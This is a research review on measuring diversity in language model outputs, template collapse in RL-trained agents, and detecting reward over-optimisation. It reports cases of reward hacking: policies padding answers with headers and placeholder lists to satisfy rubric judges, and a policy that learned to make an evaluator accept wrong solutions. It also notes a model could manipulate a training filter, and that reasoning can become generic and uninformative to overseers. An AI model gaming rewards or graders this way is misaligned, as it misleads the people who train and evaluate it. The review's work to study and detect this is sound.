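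*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also compared the measures on summaries of news articles by six models. It recommends reporting the repetition of long n-grams across responses, self-BLEU, and the compression ratio, always alongside length. The compression ratio is the size of all the responses joined together, divided by the size of that text after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so its ratio is high. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the n-gram measures and is much faster to compute. Self-BLEU added mostly separate information and depended little on length.

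### Similarity of meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of responses to a prompt,

[2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs i < j,

where e₁, …, eₙ are the vectors. Identical vectors have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

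The average distance between pairs of responses is only weakly sensitive to the number of different ideas. If responses fall into equally common groups, with a distance of 0 within groups and 1 between them, going from 10 groups to 50 raises the average only from about 0.90 to 0.98. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three components of diversity: the number of groups (variety), how evenly items are spread across them (balance) and how far apart the groups are (disparity). They tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items in which only one component changed at a time. Several measures beat average pairwise distance, the one researchers use most, on all three components. The best overall was graph entropy, which links the embedding vectors in a network and measures the network's structure. These results may not hold for the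 16 or 50 responses that researchers typically draw for one prompt.

*The Vendi Score (2022)* introduced a measure that extends the effective number to responses without fixed categories. It starts with an n × n matrix K of the similarities between n responses, where each response has a similarity of 1 with itself. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, numbers that describe how much of the responses' spread lies in each independent direction. It is 1 when all responses are identical and n when none has any similarity to another. If the similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the score equals the effective number of categories. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that give rare kinds of response more or less weight.

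Responses to the same prompt share a topic, so their cosine similarity is rarely close to 0. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.7 between responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. If every pair of ideas had that similarity, ten equally common ideas, each always worded identically, would have a Vendi score of only 3.2. The score is therefore better for comparing two models than for estimating how many ideas either has.

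Clustering algorithms give a direct count of semantic groups, but the count depends on the algorithm. Schaeffer and colleagues clustered metaphors about 12 topics and found 6 to 17 clusters per topic with one method, 4 to 23 with another and 22 to 41 with a third. A language model can label ideas instead, which avoids embeddings but makes the count depend on which ideas the model labels as the same.

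### Answer entropy, token entropy and sampling settings

For questions with short final answers, researchers can compute entropy from the share of responses that give each answer, without using embeddings. This answer entropy is zero if every response gives the same answer, even if the responses reach it by different methods.

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over positions in its responses. Training software can compute it with little extra computation, but it may not reveal a change of strategy. Suppose a model chooses algebra or code with equal probability at its first token and is then certain of every later token. In a 500-token response, this choice contributes one bit in total, or 0.002 bits per token. If the model stopped using code, the average would fall by only 0.002 bits. Conversely, a model that keeps rephrasing one argument can have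 high token entropy.

All of these measures depend on how researchers sample the responses. Temperature, T, controls randomness by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. A 90/10 choice becomes 75/25 at T = 2 and about 99/1 at T = 0.5. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, so with p = 0.9 the less likely option in a 90/10 choice is never sampled. Different settings can therefore produce differences that look like effects of training. High temperatures also produce incoherent text, which can score as highly diverse, so Qiu and colleagues filtered out irrelevant and incomplete responses before measuring.

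The number of responses also affects these statistics. A strategy with a 1% share appears at least once in 16 responses about 15% of the time, and in 256 responses about 92% of the time. Counts of clusters or strategies therefore rise with the sample size. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of responses, and distinct-n falls as more text is pooled. Average pairwise similarity doesn't change systematically with sample size, although it is noisier in small samples.

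### Repetition within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the embedding similarity of responses to open-ended questions on a large scale. They extracted about 26,000 questions from real conversations with chatbots and selected 100 that people had verified as open-ended. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail, with 50 responses from each model to each question, sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

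Each model's responses to the same question were highly similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and question. Responses from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a collection of iPhone cases.

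Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each question and counted how many models had produced them. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the result is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

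The convergence these similarities show depends on the comparison used. Random pairs of responses had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but they mostly answered different questions, and Jiang and colleagues describe them as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using pairs of responses that express different ideas in answer to the same question. Of these pairs, 20% or 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of all pairs from the same model and question exceeded 0.8, even with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. The stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than the random pairs suggest.

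Neither study has a matched set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often makes the comparison may be reproducing a human preference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of them. The Hivemind study also compares finished models and doesn't identify the cause of their similarities, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from reward training.

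Jiang and colleagues offer one possible link to rewards. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The correlation was weaker among responses that people rated as similarly good. They argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which could lead training to favour one of them. The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because restricting any sample to a narrow range of ratings tends to lower the correlation, even when the reward model doesn't have this fault.

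### Similar meaning in different forms

Qiu and colleagues tested whether embedding similarity matches what readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses from the Hivemind data, with three ratings per pair. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, rated similarity of meaning and form separately. Meaning mattered more to the overall ratings, but form contributed independently. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and only 0.140 with the form ratings, and the latter was not statistically significant. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. The best single measure for form was whether both responses or neither used a list, which had a correlation of 0.590 with the form ratings.

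One pair of responses, both defining a linear graph, had an embedding similarity of 0.852. One response was a long explanation with headings and lists of properties and applications. The other was short, and its definition contradicted its example. On a five-point scale, the raters gave the pair 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

The researchers then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures. They had removed explicit instructions about format from the prompts, and each model supplied at least 30 valid responses per prompt. To put the measures on a common scale, they calculated

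N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_intra is the average distance between responses from the same model, D_inter the distance between responses from different models, and D_random the distance between randomly chosen responses. The first two use responses to the same prompt. N is 1 when different models are as similar as repeated responses from one model, and 0 when they are as different as random pairs.

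| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| List use | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| BLEU distance | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Heading use | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

For lists, headings and stock phrases, the distance is the share of response pairs in which only one response has the feature. Two responses from the same model differed in whether they used headings only 8% of the time, compared with 40% for responses from different models. The 8% rate would result if a model used headings in about 96% of its responses to a prompt, or in about 4%. Each model thus formatted its responses consistently, but formatting differed between models, and embedding similarity mostly did not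 reflect these differences.

N is high for embeddings partly because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the same undemanding comparison. If unrelated ideas about one prompt had a distance of 0.3, for example, using that distance as the reference would lower N from 0.905 to 0.62. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances with it.

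The comparison over time covered 15 open models from five families, with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Responses from the same model became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less similar on 14 of 21. Between models, embedding distance fell by 10.0%, but sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Models became more consistent with one another in whether they used a list, but less consistent in whether they ended with a stock closing. Model size and architecture also varied between releases, so the trends can't be attributed to a single cause.

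The average embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 fell during post-training, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Over the same stages, the two models differed more often in their use of headings and of stock openings and closings. Many of these format differences were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning, before either model was trained on preferences or a verifiable reward.

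## Varied answers that ignore the prompt

A model can give many different answers to one prompt and still ignore what the prompt says. Suppose a puzzle-solving agent writes "I should plan carefully before moving" on one attempt and "Let me study the layout and choose a safe route" on the next. These count as varied on measures of within-prompt diversity, but either sentence could introduce any puzzle. Wang, Gui and colleagues (*RAGEN-2*, 2026) use the term "template collapse" for reasoning that still varies within a prompt but no longer depends on it. They studied it mainly in training agents that reason and act over several turns, and they argue that entropy, which researchers often use to monitor such training, can't detect it.

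### Two parts of variety

Let X be the prompt, including everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let Z be the reasoning it writes next. The total variety of the reasoning across all prompts is

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures within-prompt diversity, which is how much the reasoning varies when the prompt is fixed. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures prompt dependence, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt.

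Suppose there are four equally common prompts. If the model answers all of them with the same four texts, each equally often, the within-prompt entropy is 2 bits. The pooled responses also have an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is zero. If each prompt instead has its own four texts, the within-prompt entropy is still 2 bits, but the pool contains 16 texts and has an entropy of 4 bits. The mutual information is then 2 bits, which is enough to identify the prompt with certainty. The table uses this example to illustrate the four regimes that Wang and colleagues name.

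| Regime | Texts in the example | H(Z \| X) | I(X; Z) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four for each prompt, none shared | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Template collapse | The same four for every prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Compressed reasoning | One for each prompt, none shared | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same one for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within-prompt entropy can't distinguish diverse reasoning from template collapse, in which the agent ignores the prompt. Template collapse also can't be distinguished by pooled entropy from compressed reasoning, in which the agent follows the prompt closely.

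Tiwari and colleagues' policy gave the same sentence for every AIME problem, which is a low-entropy collapse. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar collapse in an agent that looked at playing cards and tried to combine them into a formula equal to 24. Only the agent's actions earned rewards. Its reasoning quickly lost variety, and it wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" in different states of the game. A larger model and twice as much training didn't prevent this. Measuring entropy would probably have revealed such a collapse, because the reasoning had stopped varying.

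### Scoring each response under every prompt

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly over all possible texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a batch of P prompts with G reasoning traces each. For each trace, they compute the log-probability that the policy assigns to it after each prompt in the batch. This step uses only existing traces and requires no new generation.

For trace k from prompt i, let L(j) be its log-probability under prompt j, and let n be its length in tokens. The researchers calculate

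matched = L(i) / n

marginal = (1/n) · log [(1/P) · Σ exp L(j)], summed over all P prompts.

The matched score measures how well the trace fits its own prompt, and the marginal score measures how well it fits the prompts in the batch on average. The mean difference between the two scores estimates prompt dependence. For example, if a trace has a log-probability of −100 under its own prompt and −105 under each of three others, the difference before division by length is 1.37 nats, close to the maximum of log 4 (about 1.39). If the trace were equally probable under all four prompts, the difference would be zero.

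The researchers also measure retrieval accuracy, which is how often a trace's own prompt gives it a higher probability than any other prompt in the batch does. Under complete template collapse, this accuracy should fall to chance, which is 1/P for a batch of P prompts. Chance is 1.56% with 64 prompts but 12.5% with eight, the number in most of their training runs, so accuracies from batches of different sizes aren't comparable.

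Dividing by length could also hide some loss of prompt dependence. If a trace becomes half as long but identifies its prompt equally well, its score per token doubles. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter during training in all eight cases they examined. They interpret the shortening itself as a sign of template collapse. However, one of the eight cases used the filtering they recommend to counter collapse, so shorter reasoning isn't specific to collapse.

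Responses can score high on the retrieval test and still follow a template, because repeating a few details from a prompt can be enough to identify it. The "thoghtwise" summaries that Stiennon and colleagues printed would probably pass easily, since each one described its own post. The test detects reasoning that ignores the prompt, but it doesn't detect when the policy reuses one layout or strategy and fills it in differently each time.

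*Translation with Thought* (2026) compares reasoning traces more simply, using sentence embeddings. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between traces across 15 subject domains for a translation model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 0.51 for one trained with the paper's own method. The high similarity suggests a shared template, but a single average can't show whether traces for the same prompt still varied.

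### How well the measure predicts performance

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 updates, usually with eight prompts per update and 16 attempts at each. Their four main tasks were Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole), school-style mathematics questions, and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). In a run without their filtering method, retrieval accuracy fell early while within-prompt entropy rose sharply. Task success fell later, so the retrieval test could have served as an early warning. Checking the output format would not have helped, because in some runs nearly all outputs followed the required format even though mutual information was low.

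The researchers then compared runs with different strengths of entropy bonus, KL penalty and filtering. The best mutual-information measure had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with task success, so runs that ranked higher on one tended to rank higher on the other. The entropy measures had correlations with task success between −0.11 and −0.14.

This is modest evidence. A correlation of 0.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variation in rank, and it is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest among several related measures. Wang and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. With 20 runs, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.06 to 0.71. Their claim that entropy "points in the wrong direction" also relies heavily on correlations close to zero. Filtering was also one of the things they varied. If it improves both prompt dependence and performance, the two will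 be correlated across runs even if neither affects the other.

In their other results, runs whose answers depended more on the prompt did not always solve more puzzles. In one Sokoban comparison, a method that kept every prompt but dropped half of the attempts scored 0.20 on a mutual-information measure, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training, yet it solved more puzzles (16.8% against 12.9%). In a separate set of Sokoban experiments on different ways of filtering, the most successful run solved 45% of the puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of 36%, well below the unfiltered run's 54%. The run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, solved only 16% and later collapsed. Across the 12 distinct runs in that set, the rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and success is about −0.16. Twelve runs are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a developer can't choose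 between runs by prompt dependence alone.

Entropy is also an imperfect monitor of agents. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found that entropy repeatedly rises sharply and subsides during agent training, whereas in single-turn reasoning it typically falls and stays low. A reading from one checkpoint could therefore depend largely on where in the cycle it was taken.

### When the reward gives no direction

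Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. For a prompt x with G attempts, the part of the update that comes from the reward is

g(x) = (1/G) · Σ A · ∇ log π(attempt | x),

where A is an attempt's reward minus the group's average, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in weights that would make that attempt more probable. If all 16 attempts fail, every A is zero and the reward contributes nothing. More generally, the size of g(x) can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already proved that the expected gradient nearly vanishes in this situation, including under PPO.

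The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they keep changing the weights. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. They argue that these terms dominate on low-variance prompts and gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

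Good evidence shows that the reward's influence fades. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also reports that the KL term dominated the updates on mathematics problems where every attempt earned the same reward. It is less clear that the two remaining terms erase prompt dependence. An entropy bonus could erase it. In the example with 16 texts, a very strong bonus would make the model choose evenly among all 16 for every prompt, which would raise the within-prompt entropy to 4 bits and reduce the mutual information to zero.

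The KL penalty should have a different effect, because it draws the policy towards the reference policy's response to the same prompt, and that response depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix that a policy close enough to the reference policy also has similar mutual information. In their runs, strengthening either the KL penalty or the entropy bonus kept the mutual-information measures stable, while the run without these interventions deteriorated. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two terms cause the collapse. Random noise in the updates, which is also part of the researchers' explanation, may matter more.

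Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reward variance more directly on Sokoban. They ranked the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking.

| Prompts used for training | Puzzles solved (%) | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
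| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Answers depended less on the prompt when rewards varied less, but entropy showed no such trend. This result shows that the choice of prompts matters, but not why. The model sometimes solves the prompts with varied rewards, so it has successes to learn from. That could explain the difference in performance even if the KL and entropy terms erased nothing.

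Low prompt dependence is not evidence of over-optimisation on its own. Whatever the exact mechanism, the proposed cause is that the reward has too little influence on the policy, whereas an over-optimised policy has been fitted too closely to its reward. Success on the rewarded task itself can also fall. Low prompt dependence also needs a different remedy. Stopping earlier or increasing the KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward, but neither makes a reward more informative on prompts where every attempt earns the same score.

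When a policy has learned a stock answer that earns the maximum reward on every prompt, its rewards no longer vary, so they give it no incentive to start using the prompt again.

### Training only where rewards vary

If prompts with nearly constant rewards do harm, a developer can leave them out. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If three of eight prompts have variances of 5, 4 and 1 and the rest have zero, the method keeps the first two, which account for 9 of the total of 10. In one Sokoban run, it kept an average of 3.2 of the eight prompts.

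The next table shows the highest success rate, in per cent, that Qwen2.5-3B reached during training, first without filtering and then with it. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
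| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

When other models and sizes are included, filtering raised the success rate in 30 of 40 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in eight. The largest gains were on FrozenLake, where a small vision-language model given images as input went from 19.5% to 79.0%. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret, since a score of 20% on the 512 test prompts has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

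The benefit of filtering also varies between experiments, from 8 to 20 points in four Sokoban comparisons with the same model and the same 90% setting. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline, which trained on only eight different puzzles per update. When the researchers instead used one attempt at each of 128 puzzles, keeping the total number of attempts the same, the model solved 23.6% without filtering. With 16 attempts at each of eight puzzles, it reached that figure only with filtering. Filtering did shorten each training step by 26–41%, because fewer attempts entered the gradient calculation.

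Variance is a useful guide only when it reflects the quality of the attempts. In FrozenLake, Wang and colleagues made the ice more slippery so that chance affected the results more. Filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random, but gave no advantage at 80–100%. Filtering also reduced success by five points in a FrozenLake run where all prompts had similar reward variances, because discarding some of them had little benefit.

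Less selective versions of this idea were already common. *CAST* (2026) explains that DAPO keeps prompts with both correct and incorrect responses and replaces those whose responses all earn the same reward. Some researchers prefer to keep the same-reward prompts and give them a different training signal, for instance by penalising wrong answers more heavily when the model is confident. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested two such methods that don't need a stronger model as a teacher. It found that adding them to a version of GRPO that reuses earlier prompts changed the results little.

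Filtering changes which prompts a model learns from. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run and prompts classed as unlearnable to 2.14, because a group of identical rewards contributes nothing to an update. A stricter filter would reduce the second figure further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration, and that a capable model could learn to artificially vary its rewards to influence which prompts the filter keeps.

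### When one procedure suits every prompt

Low prompt dependence can be harmless, since some tasks have a single procedure that works every time. An agent that sorts lists might begin each answer with the same plan to compare neighbouring items and swap them where necessary. If it writes only this plan before the sorted list, its reasoning contains no information about the prompt, but the answer can still be right. If it also writes out each comparison, the numbers identify the prompt and the mutual information is high, although the method is the same. The measure therefore depends on how much of its working a model writes down.

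Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found cases that resemble the agent with the generic plan in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether the probability of the model's answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the tasks. On a matrix-manipulation task, the reasoning shrank to a high-level plan while accuracy improved.

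Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where its written reasoning had become vague and unimportant to the answer, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, or better. The model could evidently work out these answers without writing down the steps, so a generic introduction reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problem it accompanied. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and better on problems unlike those in training. The result shows that reasoning can be unrelated to the prompt without lowering accuracy, but it may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning, because these models learned by imitation on formal tasks.

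A developer who finds low mutual information can also apply the retrieval test to the agent's actions or final answers. In Sokoban, the right moves depend on where the boxes are, so moves that fit every puzzle equally well would be a clear failure. If the moves still suit the puzzle and only the reasoning has become generic, the agent may perform as well as before, but anyone who reads its reasoning to check its decisions will learn little.

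## Telling over-optimisation from ordinary specialisation

When a model's answers become less varied during reward training, the model may have specialised by dropping approaches that don't work. It may also be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

Checking for narrowed outputs can miss over-optimisation, because quality can fall while answers stay varied. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that comes close to this. A model trained to satisfy lists of grading criteria for science questions lost 16 points on its gold score, although its answers didn't settle on a single template.

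| Outputs | Gold measure | Example | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Falls | Stiennon and colleagues' "thoghtwise" summaries | Correct |
| Narrow | Does not fall | The small *Echo Chamber* model that settled on one code format as its accuracy rose | False |
| Stay varied | Falls | Yang and colleagues' science run | Missed |
| Stay varied | Does not fall | Chen, Zheng and colleagues' gated training, which raised pass@1 and kept pass@256 steady | Correctly silent |

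The first row can also include failures that aren't over-optimisation. In another *Echo Chamber* run, for example, the model's outputs narrowed and its accuracy fell even though the checker was correct.

The same figures can also be interpreted in opposite ways. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a case from a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Bajaj counts this as a failure that the accuracy measure did not detect. But a system that had several equally good answers and stopped giving some of them would produce the same numbers.

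Narrowing is stronger evidence of over-optimisation when fewer healthy runs narrow. Suppose that 20% of training runs over-optimise and that 90% of those narrow. If 60% of healthy runs also narrow, a run that narrows has a 27% chance of being over-optimised. If only 10% of healthy runs narrow, the chance is 69%. These rates are invented, but the many cases of narrowing under a correct reward suggest that the true rate for healthy runs is closer to 60% than to 10%.

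### Narrowing with another cause

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, is a well-documented example of blaming the wrong cause. It compares text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed instructions, with davinci, the original pretrained model. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave single tokens a probability above 99%. It also strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

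Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending, once word for word.

The post's original title attributed the model's habits to RLHF. janus later added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. For months, janus had discussed the model's habits "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. The habits had strengthened the belief that the model was trained with RLHF, because RLHF seemed a satisfying explanation for them.

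The correction doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. OpenAI had said that it trained the model on the same human feedback data, by a "similar but slightly different" method. But the episode shows that nobody could identify the training method from the outputs, even with the pretrained model for comparison. Any stage of training between the two models could have caused the difference. In Olmo 3's Think lineage, for example, most of the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning.

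Comparing the model with the supervised model it was just before reward training avoids this problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It takes the responses that earned more proxy reward than the supervised model's and measures the share of these that a trusted check rejects. Under several reward designs, that share was higher than among all responses, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from bad answers.

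### Too uniform or too varied

Imitation alone can leave a model's answers too uniform, and it can also leave them too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both errors with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For longer responses, they use the average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculate

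R = model's collision probability / target's collision probability,

where the target is the population that the model should resemble, such as the people who answered a survey. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as the target. If R is below 1, the model is more varied than the target.

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, which gives a collision probability of 0.5. Two models trained on small samples might learn 60/40 splits in opposite directions. Their average matches the human split, but each has a collision probability of 0.52, so R is 1.04. Now suppose people split 90/10, for a collision probability of 0.82, and a model has so far learned only a 70/30 split. Its collision probability is 0.58, so R is 0.71.

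For a next token with target probabilities p, the average over many training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + |b|² + 2 p·b) / Σp²,

where b is the average error in the model's probabilities and the variance measures how much they differ from run to run. The first two terms in the brackets can only make the model more uniform. The third can have either sign, and in the 90/10 example it outweighs the others.

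Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-following models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. The models that began below 1 therefore became less varied as they came to resemble human programmers, an improvement that an alarm for falling diversity would have flagged as a fault.

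None of these experiments involved training a model on a reward, but they suggest a way to separate the causes of uniform output. If a model is too uniform because it has seen too few examples, more examples should help. The researchers point out that more preference data does not remove narrowing built into a reward objective.

### A peak that the training judge missed

The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* shows how over-optimisation can escape notice. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, each with a rubric of about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 1,000 HealthBench-Hard questions with separate physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive model, both graded these answers,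 and the researchers took Claude's grades as the gold measure.

The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

If one judge were more generous by a fixed amount, the two curves would still rise and fall together. The researchers acknowledge that a gold judge that became harsher as the policy's style changed could produce the divergence, but the individual grades fit exploitation better. At step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% of the criteria were accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by Claude, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

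Counting headers or charting response lengths would eventually have revealed the problem. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Token entropy was also lower than in runs with the researchers' remedy, at 0.295 compared with 0.347 in science, with a smaller gap in medicine.

It is less clear whether these statistics would have given a warning in time. The entropy figures are averages over steps 300 to 600, which began after the medical peak, and they compare different runs rather than track one run from its start. A header count would have been a useful warning if headers had multiplied by step 200, but if they multiplied only by step 400, it would just have confirmed the damage. Counting headers in saved answers from every checkpoint would show when they multiplied.

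The science run with the remedy shows the risk of relying on entropy. Its answers stayed more varied than those from the run without the remedy, but its gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in the other run. A developer who took variety as a sign of health would have missed most of that decline.

### Changing the criteria at every step

The remedy, rubric dropout, omits a random share of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A neat layout that satisfies "well-organized" then earns credit only when that criterion is included, while a good answer tends to score well whichever criteria remain.

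Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each is independently removed 50% of the time, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and removes them together, which raises the chance to 50%.

The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model, with each run's peak in brackets.

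| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% (31.2%) | 50.4% (67.5%) |
| About 30% | 29.2% (30.9%) | 56.8% (69.4%) |
| About 50% | 30.1% (31.5%) | 57.4% (69.8%) |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a model about ten points better than the later average with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't search for the peak. Too high a dropout rate also hurts performance. In medicine, a rate of 60% gave 27.7%, slightly worse than no dropout.

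The medical gains are also small compared with the differences between repeated runs. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while the ordinary run averaged 23.2%. Their reported three-point gain for this model comes from the better run and would vanish with the other. The seven-point science gain at the larger size is more convincing, though it also needs repeating.

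### Attempts at automatic detection

If a gold measure is practical to run, the simplest way to detect over-optimisation is to track that measure directly. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a shared computing cluster should halt a training job after two consecutive drops in its evaluation score and keep the best checkpoint. In its main test, 98.3% of the jobs this rule stopped were over-optimised (precision), and the rule stopped 99.3% of all over-optimised jobs (recall). An alternative rule, which stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off, had a precision of 57.0% and a recall of 38.3%.

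The researchers simulated all of these runs, using curves in which healthy runs improve steadily, apart from noise, and over-optimised ones rise to a peak and then fall. The rule detects exactly that fall. They also made the loss level off at similar times in both kinds of run, so the loss rule could not separate them. With the noisiest scores they tried, *EvalStop*'s precision fell to 81.1% and its recall to 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is a trial on real training records.

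Over-optimisation sometimes causes accuracy to fall in real training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a policy according to another model's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Stopping training when validation accuracy fell avoided the collapse, as did giving the evaluator known answers for 1% of the prompts.

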